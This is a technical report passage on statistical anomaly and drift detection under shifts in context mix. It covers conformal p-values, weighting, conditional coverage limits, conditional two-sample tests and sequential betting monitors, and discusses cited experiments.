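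First, if anomaly detection is unlearnable in one context, conditioning does not make it learnable there. Suppose an algorithm could learn to detect anomalies in every context, including this one. An engineer with data from only this context could invent records for the others, run the algorithm on all of them and keep the detector for this context. The engineer would then have learned to detect anomalies where that is impossible, so no such algorithm can exist.

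Second, conditioning can make a problem learnable by separating values that pooling had mixed. Suppose a heart beats 50 to 90 times a minute at rest and 120 to 160 times during exercise, and a fault raises the resting rate to between 120 and 160. In the pooled data, faulty readings fall in the same range as normal exercise readings, so the linear condition fails. Conditioning on rest leaves a gap of 30 beats per minute between normal and faulty readings.

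If the engineer knows that the gap is more than 20 beats, the rule of accepting readings near a training record applies with τ = 20, and it accepts no faults. The normal range at rest then has only two cells, so 74 resting records guarantee an expected false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent.

Third, every context needs its own records. If exercise also needs 74 records and takes up 1 per cent of the person's time, the learner must collect 7,400 records in total, on average, to get them. At 0.01 per cent, it must collect 740,000. When contexts can be arbitrarily rare, no total fixed in advance is enough for all of them, even if each context alone is uniformly learnable. A learner with a complete list of contexts can still wait until it has 74 records from each one, so detection in every context is non-uniformly learnable.

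For a continuous context such as temperature, waiting is not enough, and the learner needs the smoothness assumption described earlier. It still needs the minimum distance of 20 beats, an assumption about faults that normal data cannot confirm in any context.

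## Which false-alarm guarantees survive a change in the mix of contexts?

The learning limits in the previous section are about missed anomalies. False alarms are easier to control, because setting a threshold requires only normal records. But a threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate for one mix of contexts may give the wrong rate for another. The guarantees below assume that p(x | c) stays the same and that no new contexts appear in deployment. Derivations and numbers without a named source are original, and the numerical examples are invented.

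### Protection from every mix

As before, r(c) is a detector's false-alarm rate in context c. Let P be the distribution of contexts in the training data. A context shift replaces P with another distribution Q, and the overall false-alarm rate becomes the average of r(c) under Q. Overlap means that any set of contexts with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

**Theorem.** The false-alarm rate is at most α under every context shift with overlap if and only if r(c) ≤ α for all contexts c outside a set of probability zero under P.

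**Proof.** Let B be the set of contexts in which r(c) exceeds α. If P(B) = 0, then Q(B) = 0 by overlap, so the average of r(c) under Q is at most α. If P(B) > 0, consider a deployment that contains only contexts from B, in the same proportions as in training. This shift has overlap, and its false-alarm rate exceeds α because it is an average of numbers that all exceed α.

An operator who wants a false-alarm guarantee that holds for every mix of contexts therefore needs conditional validity. The rate r(c) can be the rate of one fixed detector or an average over the random data used to build the detector. Most conformal guarantees apply to the average.

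Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from a similar equivalence. In the terms used here, a detector has a false-alarm rate of exactly α in almost every context if and only if

E[ f(C) (1{alarm} − α) ] = 0 for every measurable function f,

where C is the context of a normal observation, and 1{alarm} is 1 if the detector flags the observation and 0 otherwise. A function f that is never negative describes a context shift, because f(c) divided by its average is the factor by which the shift multiplies the frequency of context c.

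False-alarm guarantees survive smaller shifts more easily. Suppose that contexts are continuous and that no context can become more than M times as common. The worst shift then concentrates on the fraction 1/M of contexts with the highest r(c). The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below α under all such shifts exactly when it is at most α in every group of contexts that makes up at least 1/M of the original mix. As shown earlier, an overall rate of α/M is enough.

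### Why continuous contexts are hard

The observations that a detector accepts in each context c form a prediction set for x given c. Conditional validity is what statisticians call conditional coverage, so theorems about prediction sets apply to detectors.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved the main negative result. Barber and colleagues restate it for methods that use a finite sample and guarantee conditional coverage for any data distribution. If the context is continuous, such a method's prediction sets have infinite expected length in almost every context.

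Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that is easier to apply to detection. Such a method must accept every value of x, in every context, with probability at least 1 − α, so its power against any anomaly is at most α, no better than raising alarms at random.

To see why, suppose a factory trains a detector on n recordings of a machine whose speed varies continuously. Choose any exact speed, such as 50 revolutions per minute, and any sound, such as a loud screech. Now suppose a second factory is identical except that, with a tiny probability ε, a recording comes from exactly 50 revolutions per minute and contains the screech.

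In the second factory, the screech is the normal sound at a speed of exactly 50, because any other recording has probability zero of being at exactly that speed. A detector that is valid for every distribution must therefore accept the screech in the second factory with probability at least 1 − α. But with probability at least 1 − nε, n recordings from the second factory include no such screech, and then they look just like recordings from the first. The detector must therefore accept the screech in the first factory with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability is at least 1 − α.

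Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that this applies to every distribution with a continuous context, however smooth. A finite sample cannot rule out a spike at a single speed, so a method cannot be useful for ordinary machines and cautious only for strange ones.

Limiting the size of the shift hardly helps. Barber and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees, for every distribution, an error rate of at most α in every group with a share of at least δ, its prediction sets are essentially no shorter than those of a method with an overall error rate of αδ. Shifts that make contexts up to ten times as common correspond to δ = 0.1, so for α = 1 per cent the overall rate is about 0.1 per cent.

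Useful guarantees must therefore restrict the contexts, the shifts or the distributions. The table lists five options.

| Method | What it requires | Context shifts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled p-values | Exchangeable data | None |
| Separate p-values | A finite list of contexts, with enough records from each | Every mix of those contexts |
| Weighted p-values | The ratio of new to old context frequencies | One chosen mix |
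| A threshold fitted to a class of shifts | A class chosen in advance | Every mix in the class |
| Local thresholds | p(x \| c) that varies smoothly with c | Every mix, approximately |

### An example with two contexts

The person from earlier has a heart rate that follows N(70, 8²) at rest and N(140, 12²) during exercise. They spend 10 per cent of their time exercising. Their monitor is calibrated on 999 normal readings, 900 from rest and 99 from exercise. The anomaly score S is the distance in beats per minute from the mean for the current activity. This score uses the context but does not adjust for the greater variation in heart rate during exercise.

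The table shows the thresholds that three methods would reach with unlimited data at α = 1 per cent, and the resulting false-alarm rates for three mixes.

| Method | Threshold at rest | Threshold during exercise | 10% exercise | 50% exercise | 90% exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 22.7 | 22.7 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Separate | 20.6 | 30.9 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Weighted for 50% exercise | 28.0 | 28.0 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

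#### Pooled p-values

The ordinary conformal p-value compares the new score with all n calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ:

p = (1 + number of Sᵢ ≥ S) / (n + 1).

If the new reading is normal and exchangeable with the n calibration readings, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, apart from ties. So the probability that p ≤ α is at most α.

A context shift breaks exchangeability, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds. In the example, the pooled threshold flags 0.5 per cent of normal readings at rest and 5.9 per cent during exercise, so the overall false-alarm rate rises with the share of readings taken during exercise. Scoring each reading by the size of its Z-score for the activity, as described earlier, would prevent this, but only if the standard deviations are correct, which the conformal guarantee does not ensure.

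#### Separate p-values

With a finite list of contexts, the detector can compare each score only with the n_c calibration scores from the same context:

p = (1 + number of Sᵢ ≥ S with cᵢ = c) / (n_c + 1).

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives a false-alarm rate of at most α in each context, averaged over calibration samples. The guarantee therefore holds for every mix of contexts, by the theorem above. The technique is a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the data into non-overlapping groups and calibrates each separately.

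The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n_c + 1), so at α = 1 per cent the detector needs at least 99 normal records in each context to be able to raise an alarm there. The 99 exercise readings are just enough, and the detector flags a new exercise reading only if its score exceeds all of theirs. With 98, the guarantee would still hold, but the detector would never raise an alarm during exercise.

Splitting a continuous context into bins, with a separate threshold for each, keeps the average false-alarm rate in each bin at or below α. This guarantee still holds if some bins become more common than others, but it can fail if the mix of contexts within a bin changes. For example, if a bin called "exercise" covers both walking and running, someone who switches from walking to running can get too many false alarms.

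#### Weighted p-values

An analyst who knows the new mix can give more weight to calibration records from contexts that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method for prediction sets. Let w(c) be the frequency of context c in deployment divided by its frequency in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is

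p = [w(c) + Σ w(cᵢ) 1{Sᵢ ≥ S}] / [w(c) + Σ w(cᵢ)].

The proof conditions on the values of all n + 1 records, but not on which one is new. Without a shift, each record is equally likely to be the new one. A shift multiplies the joint density of the records by the new record's w. The original density is the same in every order, so the probability that a given record is the new one is proportional to its w. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all records that score at least as high as the new one, so it is at most α with probability at most α.

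If the person starts exercising half the time, the weight w is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for rest and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for exercise. The weighted threshold gives an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for this mix, averaged over 0.05 per cent at rest and 2.0 per cent during exercise. The threshold does not protect against further changes in the mix. If exercise rises to 90 per cent of the time, the overall rate rises to 1.8 per cent.

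Weighting can also reduce power. If a fault raises the resting heart rate by 25 beats per minute, the pooled detector catches 61 per cent of the faulty readings, the weighted detector 35 per cent, and the separate thresholds 71 per cent.

Unequal weights also make the calibration data less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(Σ w(cᵢ))² / Σ w(cᵢ)².

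In the example, the 999 weighted readings set a threshold about as precisely as 360 unweighted ones would. The smallest possible weighted p-value for a new exercise reading is 5/(995 + 5), or 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a pooled p-value and 1 per cent for a separate one. If the target mix were all exercise, the resting readings would have zero weight, and the weighted and separate p-values for exercise would be identical.

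Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. The context was five variables, such as frequency and airspeed, and the observation was the sound level. They created a shift by resampling the test records and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. In terms of false alarms, the target rate was 10 per cent. The unweighted method's rate was 17.8 per cent after the shift, and weighting reduced it to 9.2 per cent.

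The weights usually have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish calibration contexts from deployment contexts and used its odds as weights. The false-alarm rate was 9.0 per cent, so estimating the weights did little harm with five variables. They point out that when a change in one simple variable causes the whole shift, the weights depend only on that variable and are easier to estimate than a ratio of high-dimensional densities.

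### Many shifts at once

The method of Gibbs and colleagues covers more than one known mix of contexts but not every possible mix. The analyst chooses a class of functions f of the context, each describing a shift in the mix, and the method gives the correct false-alarm rate for every shift in that class. The threshold becomes a function g(c) of the context c.

Quantile regression, which fits a chosen quantile of the scores as a function of context, shows how this is possible. If it selects g from the class, the fitted function approximately satisfies

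Σ f(cᵢ) (1{Sᵢ > g(cᵢ)} − α) = 0

for every f in the class, which is the sample version of the earlier equivalence. Gibbs and colleagues include the new record in the fit, which turns the approximation into a guarantee. In their simulations, plain quantile regression could produce far too many errors even with fairly large samples.

The class can describe groups that overlap, such as "exercising" and "over 50", which Mondrian calibration does not allow. For k groups, the false-alarm rate in a group G lies between

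α − k / ((n + 1) P(G)) and α,

where P(G) is the group's share of the data. With four groups, 999 calibration records and α = 5 per cent, the rate in a group with a share of 10 per cent is between 1 and 5 per cent. A randomised version of the method gives exactly α.

A class can also describe gradual shifts. Suppose a machine's speed is spread evenly between 0 and 100 revolutions per minute during calibration, and the class contains all linear functions of speed. The guarantee covers a deployment with f(c) = c/50, in which the machine spends three quarters of its time above 50 instead of half. It also covers the opposite shift towards low speeds, but not a deployment in which the machine always runs at 50.

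An exact guarantee is impossible for very flexible classes, so Gibbs and colleagues estimate the error rate under each shift. In a simulated example with two shifts, the estimates closely matched the actual rates. An operator can therefore learn in advance which shifts would cause trouble.

### What smoothness adds

When p(x | c) varies smoothly with the context, methods that use records from nearby contexts can achieve conditional coverage in the limit, as the sample grows and the neighbourhoods shrink. Barber and colleagues cite an extensive literature on this setting.

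A finite-sample bound follows from the smoothness condition given earlier, in which the integral of |p(x | c) − p(x | c′)| is at most W‖c − c′‖^γ. Divide a single context variable into bins of width h, and use the same set of accepted observations throughout each bin. The false-alarm rates of any two contexts in a bin then differ by at most Wh^γ/2. Separate calibration keeps the bin's average at or below α, so

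r(c) ≤ α + Wh^γ/2

in every context, and by the theorem the same bound holds for every mix.

For example, suppose the machine's normal sound level is normally distributed, with a mean that rises by 0.01 standard deviations for each revolution per minute (rpm). With α = 1 per cent and bins 5 rpm wide, the bound is 3 per cent, and 20 bins at 99 records each require 1,980 records. Bins 0.25 rpm wide reduce the bound to 1.1 per cent but require 39,600 records. The analyst must also assume a value for W, because no finite sample can rule out a sudden change at one speed.

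### One calibration sample

Conformal guarantees usually average over possible calibration samples, but an operator has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, therefore define a stronger property, validity given the calibration sample. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples, the p-values are valid for the sample at hand:

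P(p ≤ t | calibration sample) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

Ordinary conformal p-values control the false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets, but not for every calibration set. Suppose a detector flags a reading if its score exceeds the scores of 99 independent normal readings. Its false-alarm rate averages 1 per cent over all possible draws of those 99 readings. For a single draw, the rate exceeds 2 per cent with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14 per cent, and exceeds 3 per cent with probability 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent.

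This matters more when there are many contexts. With 100 contexts and 99 records in each, about 14 contexts will have a false-alarm rate above 2 per cent, and the highest rate will typically be about 5 per cent. If deployment shifts towards the worst context, the operator gets about five times as many false alarms as intended, even though every separate p-value is valid on average.

With more data and a stricter threshold, a detector can keep its false-alarm rate within a limit with high probability. For one context, 230 records are enough to keep the rate at or below 1 per cent with a probability of 90 per cent, if the detector raises an alarm only when a new score exceeds the scores of all 230. For 100 contexts, 688 records in each are enough to keep all 100 rates at or below 1 per cent with the same probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that such guarantees require independent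 records, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones.

Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid at all thresholds at once. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) tests several such adjustments on space shuttle data. The adjustments made bad outcomes from unlucky calibration samples less severe, but the detector also found fewer anomalies.

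### Controlling false discoveries

Many alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 readings are anomalous, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 10 false alarms, so about half of all alarms are false even if the detector catches every anomaly. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, where the share is counted as zero if there are no alarms.

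To keep this rate at or below 10 per cent in a batch of m readings, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.1k/m. It then flags the readings with the k smallest p-values.

The readings share a calibration sample, so their p-values are not independent. If the calibration scores are unusually low, all the p-values are smaller. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure remains valid despite this dependence, but that Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test a whole batch, does not. The same proof works for separate p-values under any mix of contexts, because readings from different contexts share no calibration records. But the procedure controls the share of false alarms over all contexts together, so the alarms in one context could still be mostly false.

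The procedure also needs very small p-values to flag only a few readings in a large batch. With 99 calibration records per context, no p-value can be below 0.01. In a batch of 1,000 readings, the threshold 0.1k/m stays below 0.01 until k reaches 100, so the procedure flags either at least 100 readings or none.

Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that weighted p-values can also lack the kind of positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof relies on. The procedure may still work well, but its finite-sample guarantee no longer applies. Jin and Candès developed a replacement, weighted conformalized selection, that restores the guarantee if the weights are correct.

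### Experiments with weighted detection

In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) measured how much weighting reduces power when data are scarce. They used nine standard data sets, with 20 random splits of each, and aimed for a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. About 5 per cent of the test records were anomalies.

An anomaly with weight w cannot have a weighted p-value below w/(w + Σwᵢ), however extreme its score. Multiplying the new record's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1 removes this minimum and keeps each p-value valid, but the detector may then miss an extreme anomaly because of an unlucky draw. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of the weighted calibration scores and reading the p-value from its tail. This also removes the minimum, without adding random noise, but it is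 valid only as the amount of data grows without limit, and only if the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

The table shows the average power on seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Normal records | Ordinary | Weighted | Weighted, random | Smooth | Weighted, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (WBC) | 106 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Radar signals | 112 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
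| Breast tumours (WDBC) | 178 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Breast tumours (Wisconsin) | 222 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Spoken vowels | 703 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 827 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Molecules (Musk) | 1,482 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weighted p-values without randomness produced no detections on five of the nine data sets, but ordinary p-values also produced none on four of these five. The main cause on those four is the shortage of data. The WBC test set, for example, had about 3 anomalies among 56 records. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag three records only if their p-values are at most 0.3/56, or 0.0054, but with 106 normal records the smallest possible p-value is about 1/107, or 0.0093.

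Weighting alone eliminated all discoveries only on the WDBC data. With 178 equally weighted records, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0056, and the procedure can flag anomalies if at least six of the 92 test records reach that value. If an anomaly had three times the average weight, its smallest possible p-value would be 0.017, and the procedure could flag it only if it flagged at least 16 records in total.

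Hennhöfer and Preisach's method of estimating the weights may have made this worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish whole calibration records from whole test records. Only the test set contained anomalies, so the classifier could learn to recognise them and give them large weights, and a large weight raises the smallest p-value a record can get. Weights based only on a separate context variable would not have this problem, as long as the fault left the context unchanged.

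The smooth method recovered much of the lost power. With weighting, its average false discovery rate ranged from 3 to 11 per cent across the nine data sets. Each average comes from only 20 splits and has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points, so the true rates could still moderately exceed the 10 per cent target.

The splits were random, so there was no deliberate shift for the weights to correct. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of weighting without its benefit. Weighting did not increase the average power of any method on any of the nine data sets.

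Hennhöfer and colleagues tested the benefit of weighting on the space shuttle data. They created a shift by selecting test records according to their position along the main direction of variation in the normal data. Weighting brought the false discovery rate back under control with both true and estimated weights. This supports the theory, but the test used only one data set, and the shift was in the observations themselves. When weights depend on the whole observation, a fault that alters many readings can look like a change of mix, and weighting then makes the faulty readings harder to detect.

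## Can a change in behaviour be told from a change in context?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that p(x | c) stays the same, so an operator needs a way to check this. A single observation is poor evidence of a change. Suppose a beta-blocker lowers the average resting heart rate of the person in the earlier example from 70 to 65 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 8. Almost every new reading still lies in the old normal range. But the average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.8, so a fall of 5 is more than six standard errors.

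With a batch of readings, the operator has to find out whether the distribution of readings within a context, p(x | c), has changed, or only how often each context occurs, p(c). The person's average over the whole day would also fall, from 77 to 70, if they stopped exercising. As before, derivations and numbers without a named source are original.

### The wildlife camera

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera that photographs wildlife day and night. A batch of images from one night may contain only wolves and owls, while the reference images also show daytime animals. An ordinary two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of records come from the same distribution, would therefore raise alarms all night. Operators often respond by making the detector less sensitive, but it may then miss an owl in a daytime batch, where there should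 be none.

Cobb and Van Looveren set three requirements for a better test:

- It should ignore any change that the new mix of contexts explains.
- It should detect changes that the mix does not explain.
- It should be most sensitive in the contexts that are most common in the new batch.

They adapt a method for measuring the effects of treatments. Treated and untreated patients may differ in age, so a fair comparison is between patients of the same age. In their version, being in the new batch replaces treatment, and the context replaces age.

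The comparison needs two assumptions. **Unconfoundedness** means that, for a given context, the change we are looking for is the only difference between the batches that affects the observation. If all the new images come from winter and the hour is the only recorded context, the test will flag the ordinary effects of winter as a change in behaviour. **Weak overlap**, the overlap condition from earlier sections, allows a batch from a single night as long as the reference data include night images.

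The method also treats records as independent given their contexts, so a burst of 20 photographs of the same owl would wrongly count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

### Comparing records from similar contexts

The test measures distance with a kernel k(x, x′), a function that is large when two observations are similar. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two batches is

average k within the reference batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches.

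With unlimited data and a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one, this is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Cobb and Van Looveren make it conditional as follows:

1. Set aside a quarter of the new records and keep their contexts.
2. For each of these contexts, calculate the squared MMD from the remaining records, giving most weight to records with similar contexts.
3. Average the results.

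The weights also correct for how many records each batch has near a given context, so a rise in night images does not by itself increase the distance.

The next step is to decide how large a distance justifies an alarm. An ordinary permutation test shuffles the records between the batches many times and checks whether the real distance exceeds most of the distances after shuffling. The test fails when the contexts differ, because shuffling gives both batches the same mix of contexts.

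Suppose the reference batch has 900 heart rates from rest and 100 from exercise, the new batch has 100 from rest and 900 from exercise, and behaviour has not changed. A test of the mean heart rate during exercise then compares 100 readings with 900. Shuffling splits the 1,000 exercise readings about evenly between the batches, so the difference in means varies less. The real difference is therefore typically 1.67 times as large as the shuffled ones, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has an actual rate of 24 per cent.

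To correct for this, the method trains a classifier to estimate the propensity score e(c), the probability that a record with context c belongs to the new batch. In the example, the score is 0.1 for rest and 0.9 for exercise. The method reassigns each record to the new batch with this probability, so the reassigned batches have about the same mixes of contexts as the real ones. It repeats this 100 times, and the p-value is the share of reassignments that give a larger distance than the real batches.

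### Results against ordinary tests

Cobb and Van Looveren simulated each context c from N(0,1) and its observation from N(c,1). For the new batch, they drew contexts from the narrower distribution N(0,σ²) but kept behaviour, the distribution of observations given context, the same. Each batch had 1,000 records. They measured the largest gap between the distribution of 100 p-values and the uniform distribution that correct p-values would follow, and reported this gap instead of false-alarm rates. For correct p-values, the gap is between 0.05 and 0.15 in 95 per cent of experiments.

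| Test | σ = 0.125 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (no shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, on reference records chosen to match the new contexts | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary, on all records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.96 means that the ordinary test, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, raised a false alarm in at least about 96 per cent of runs. The conditional test did as well as correct p-values would, but 100 runs give only a coarse check. A gap of 0.10 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 15 per cent at the same nominal level.

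The third requirement was essential. In a similar simulation with 1,024 records, averaging the distance over the contexts of both batches instead of the new batch alone raised the gap from 0.12 to 0.50.

To measure power, they used photographs from six broad groups of objects, with an image classifier's predictions as the context. They replaced the kinds of object within some groups but did not otherwise change the mix of predictions, so that the ordinary test was also valid. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing changed batches from unchanged ones at a sample size of 512.

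| Groups changed | Conditional test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Conditioning helped even without a context shift, as long as the change affected only a few groups. The ordinary test compares every image with every other, so the unchanged groups add noise.

In this experiment the context was inferred from the observation itself. This can hide a fault, as it can with single readings, but here the reason is that a change in behaviour can look like a change in the mix of contexts. Cobb and Van Looveren also tested inferred contexts on simulated data with two groups, but they moved a group by at most one standard deviation, which is usually too little to make one group look like the other.

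### Why no test works for every distribution

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove a limit on all such tests when the context is continuous. Suppose context and observation have a joint density, and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α for every pair of distributions with the same behaviour. Then its power against any change in behaviour is at most α, however large the batches are. This holds even if all the data lie within a known range. The earlier impossibility result is the equivalent for single observations.

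The proof relies on a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence can be valid for all continuous distributions and still have power above α. The theorem applies because, if we label each record with its batch z, behaviour is the same in both batches exactly when x is independent of z given c.

Shah and Peters's theorem assumes random labels, but a two-sample test starts with two batches of fixed sizes. Lee and colleagues extend the result to fixed sizes by contradiction. Suppose a valid two-sample test had power above α. We could draw a very large sample with random labels, keep the first n₁ records from one batch and the first n₂ from the other, and apply the test to them. This would give a valid test of conditional independence with power above α, which the theorem rules out.

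Suppose a machine's speed is spread evenly between 0 and 100 revolutions per minute in both batches. The machine is quiet in the reference batch and loud in the new one, so its behaviour seems to have changed.

But another explanation is that only the mix of contexts has changed. Suppose the range of speeds is divided into pairs of very narrow cells, and a coin toss for each pair decides which cell is quiet and which is loud. The machine has always been quiet at the quiet speeds and loud at the loud ones. Its operators used to run it almost entirely at quiet speeds and now run it almost entirely at loud ones.

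The two explanations give practically the same distribution of data unless two records fall in the same pair of cells. For any number of records, the cells can be so narrow that two records almost never share a pair. A test must therefore raise alarms at almost the same rate under both explanations. If that rate is at most α when only the context has changed, the test's power to detect the change in behaviour is also at most α.

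### Assumptions that restore power

Any assumption that rules out the second explanation can make a useful test possible. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several, including smoothness and good knowledge of one of the conditional distributions.

If there are **finitely many contexts**, they cannot be split into ever narrower cells. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that valid tests then exist whose power approaches 1 as the data grow. For example, an analyst can shuffle records within each context, which keeps each batch's mix of contexts unchanged.

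Under **smoothness**, the machine cannot switch between quiet and loud at neighbouring speeds, so the analyst can shuffle within narrow speed bins. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the mean normal sound level rises by 0.01 standard deviations per revolution per minute. With 1,000 records and bins one revolution per minute wide, shuffling adds at most 6.3 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. Bins a quarter as wide reduce this limit to 1.6 points, but they hold only 2.5 records each on average, which leaves little to shuffle.

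**An accurate density ratio** shows how much more common each context is in one batch than in the other. In the example, it would reveal that the operators had switched to different speeds. Cobb and Van Looveren rely on this assumption, because their propensity score determines the ratio:

e(c) / (1 − e(c)) = (n_new / n_ref) × p_new(c) / p_ref(c),

where n_new and n_ref are the sizes of the batches. If the classifier that estimates e(c) is wrong, the p-values can be wrong too.

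### Two ways to build a test

Lee and colleagues describe two general constructions. One converts any test of conditional independence into a two-sample test. The batch labels must look random, so the method draws a random number of records from each batch, with a total slightly below the number available, and shuffles them together. With 1,000 records in each batch and the settings in their experiments, it uses about 1,890 of the 2,000. In one of their examples, skipping this step changes the variance of the test statistic, so the false-alarm rate may be wrong.

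The other construction uses the fact that behaviour is the same in both batches exactly when

p₁(x, c) = [p₁(c) / p₂(c)] × p₂(x, c).

An analyst can therefore weight the second batch by the density ratio and apply an ordinary test to the pairs (x, c). For example, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish the first batch from the weighted second one. If behaviour has not changed, the classifier's weighted accuracy is 50 per cent on average. Lee and colleagues estimate the ratio on one set of records and run the test on another, because using the same records for both would bias the result. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) gives a permutation test that also uses an estimated ratio, and shows that excess false alarms come only from errors in that estimate.

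Lee and colleagues simulated ten context variables and a change that raised x by 0.5 in every context. For the large context shift, they moved four of the variables by one standard deviation, so the density ratio had no upper limit. For the small shift, they cut both distributions off at −0.5 and 0.5, which kept the ratio bounded. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that raised an alarm, with a sample size of 2,000 and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

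| Test | False alarms, large shift | Power, large shift | False alarms, small shift | Power, small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted independence test (GCM) | 4 | 70 | 6 | 93 |
| Conditional kernel test, no density ratio | 6 | 49 | 8 | 100 |
| Weighted MMD | 7 | 9 | 6 | 100 |
| Weighted classifier | 2 | 9 | 6 | 99 |
| Weighted ranks | 3 | 69 | 6 | 100 |

Unequal weights explain part of the loss of power. By the previous section's rule for effective sample size, weighting leaves the records with about 1/55 of their original information under the large shift and 73 per cent under the small one. The weighted rank test kept most of its power, perhaps because it also estimates the ratio of p(x | c) between the batches. In another simulation, where x varied much more within each context, that ratio was hard to estimate and the rank test did worse than the other weighted tests.

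No test was best in every case, and some were unreliable with little data. With a sample size of 200 and the small shift, the weighted classifier's false-alarm rate was 22 per cent. Lee and colleagues also ran the tests on superconductor data with 81 context variables. When they estimated the density ratio with a linear model, several weighted tests had false-alarm rates above the nominal rate. A more flexible model brought them much closer to it.

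### Monitoring over time

A test run every day with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has a 97 per cent probability of raising at least one false alarm in a year, if the daily results are independent.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It monitors models that predict a label from an input, so in this report's terms the input is the context and the label is the observation. Each new record receives a weighted conformal p-value, randomised so that it is uniform between 0 and 1 if behaviour is unchanged and the weights are correct.

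The method then treats the p-values as a betting game. A gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each record multiplies it by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. The gambler can divide the stake among these bets but must do so before seeing p. If the p-values are uniform and independent, each bet has an average factor of 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent, however long the game lasts.

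An alarm at 100 therefore has a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent. No bet can multiply the stake by more than 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 records. The method suits lasting changes because a single strange reading cannot raise an alarm.

The p-values must also be independent. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value was uniform but two were dependent. The corrected version allows a new observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Heart rates recorded every second violate this condition because each reading is close to the one before it.

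#### Adapting to a new mix

WATCH runs a second monitor on the contexts alone. When this monitor detects a change, WATCH starts estimating the density ratio with a classifier and uses the estimates as weights in the main monitor. The false-alarm guarantee then depends on the accuracy of these estimates.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending, with 3,000 new records and a context shift after the first 500. The shift was harmless, because the prediction intervals still contained at least 90 per cent of the true values. On average over 200 runs, the unweighted monitor's stake passed the alarm threshold, but the weighted monitor's did not.

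They also brightened some photographs in a data set. The weighted monitor raised no alarm when the brightening was slight or moderate, but it did when the brightening was severe and only 30 per cent of the photographs were unaltered. These results are averages over only five runs.

#### How long detection takes

The next table gives the average number of records between a change in behaviour and the alarm when the lifetime false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent. The comparison method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval.

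| Data | Weighted betting | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

At one record an hour, 116 records take nearly five days. The unweighted betting monitor was about as fast, so adapting to context shifts did not noticeably delay detection.

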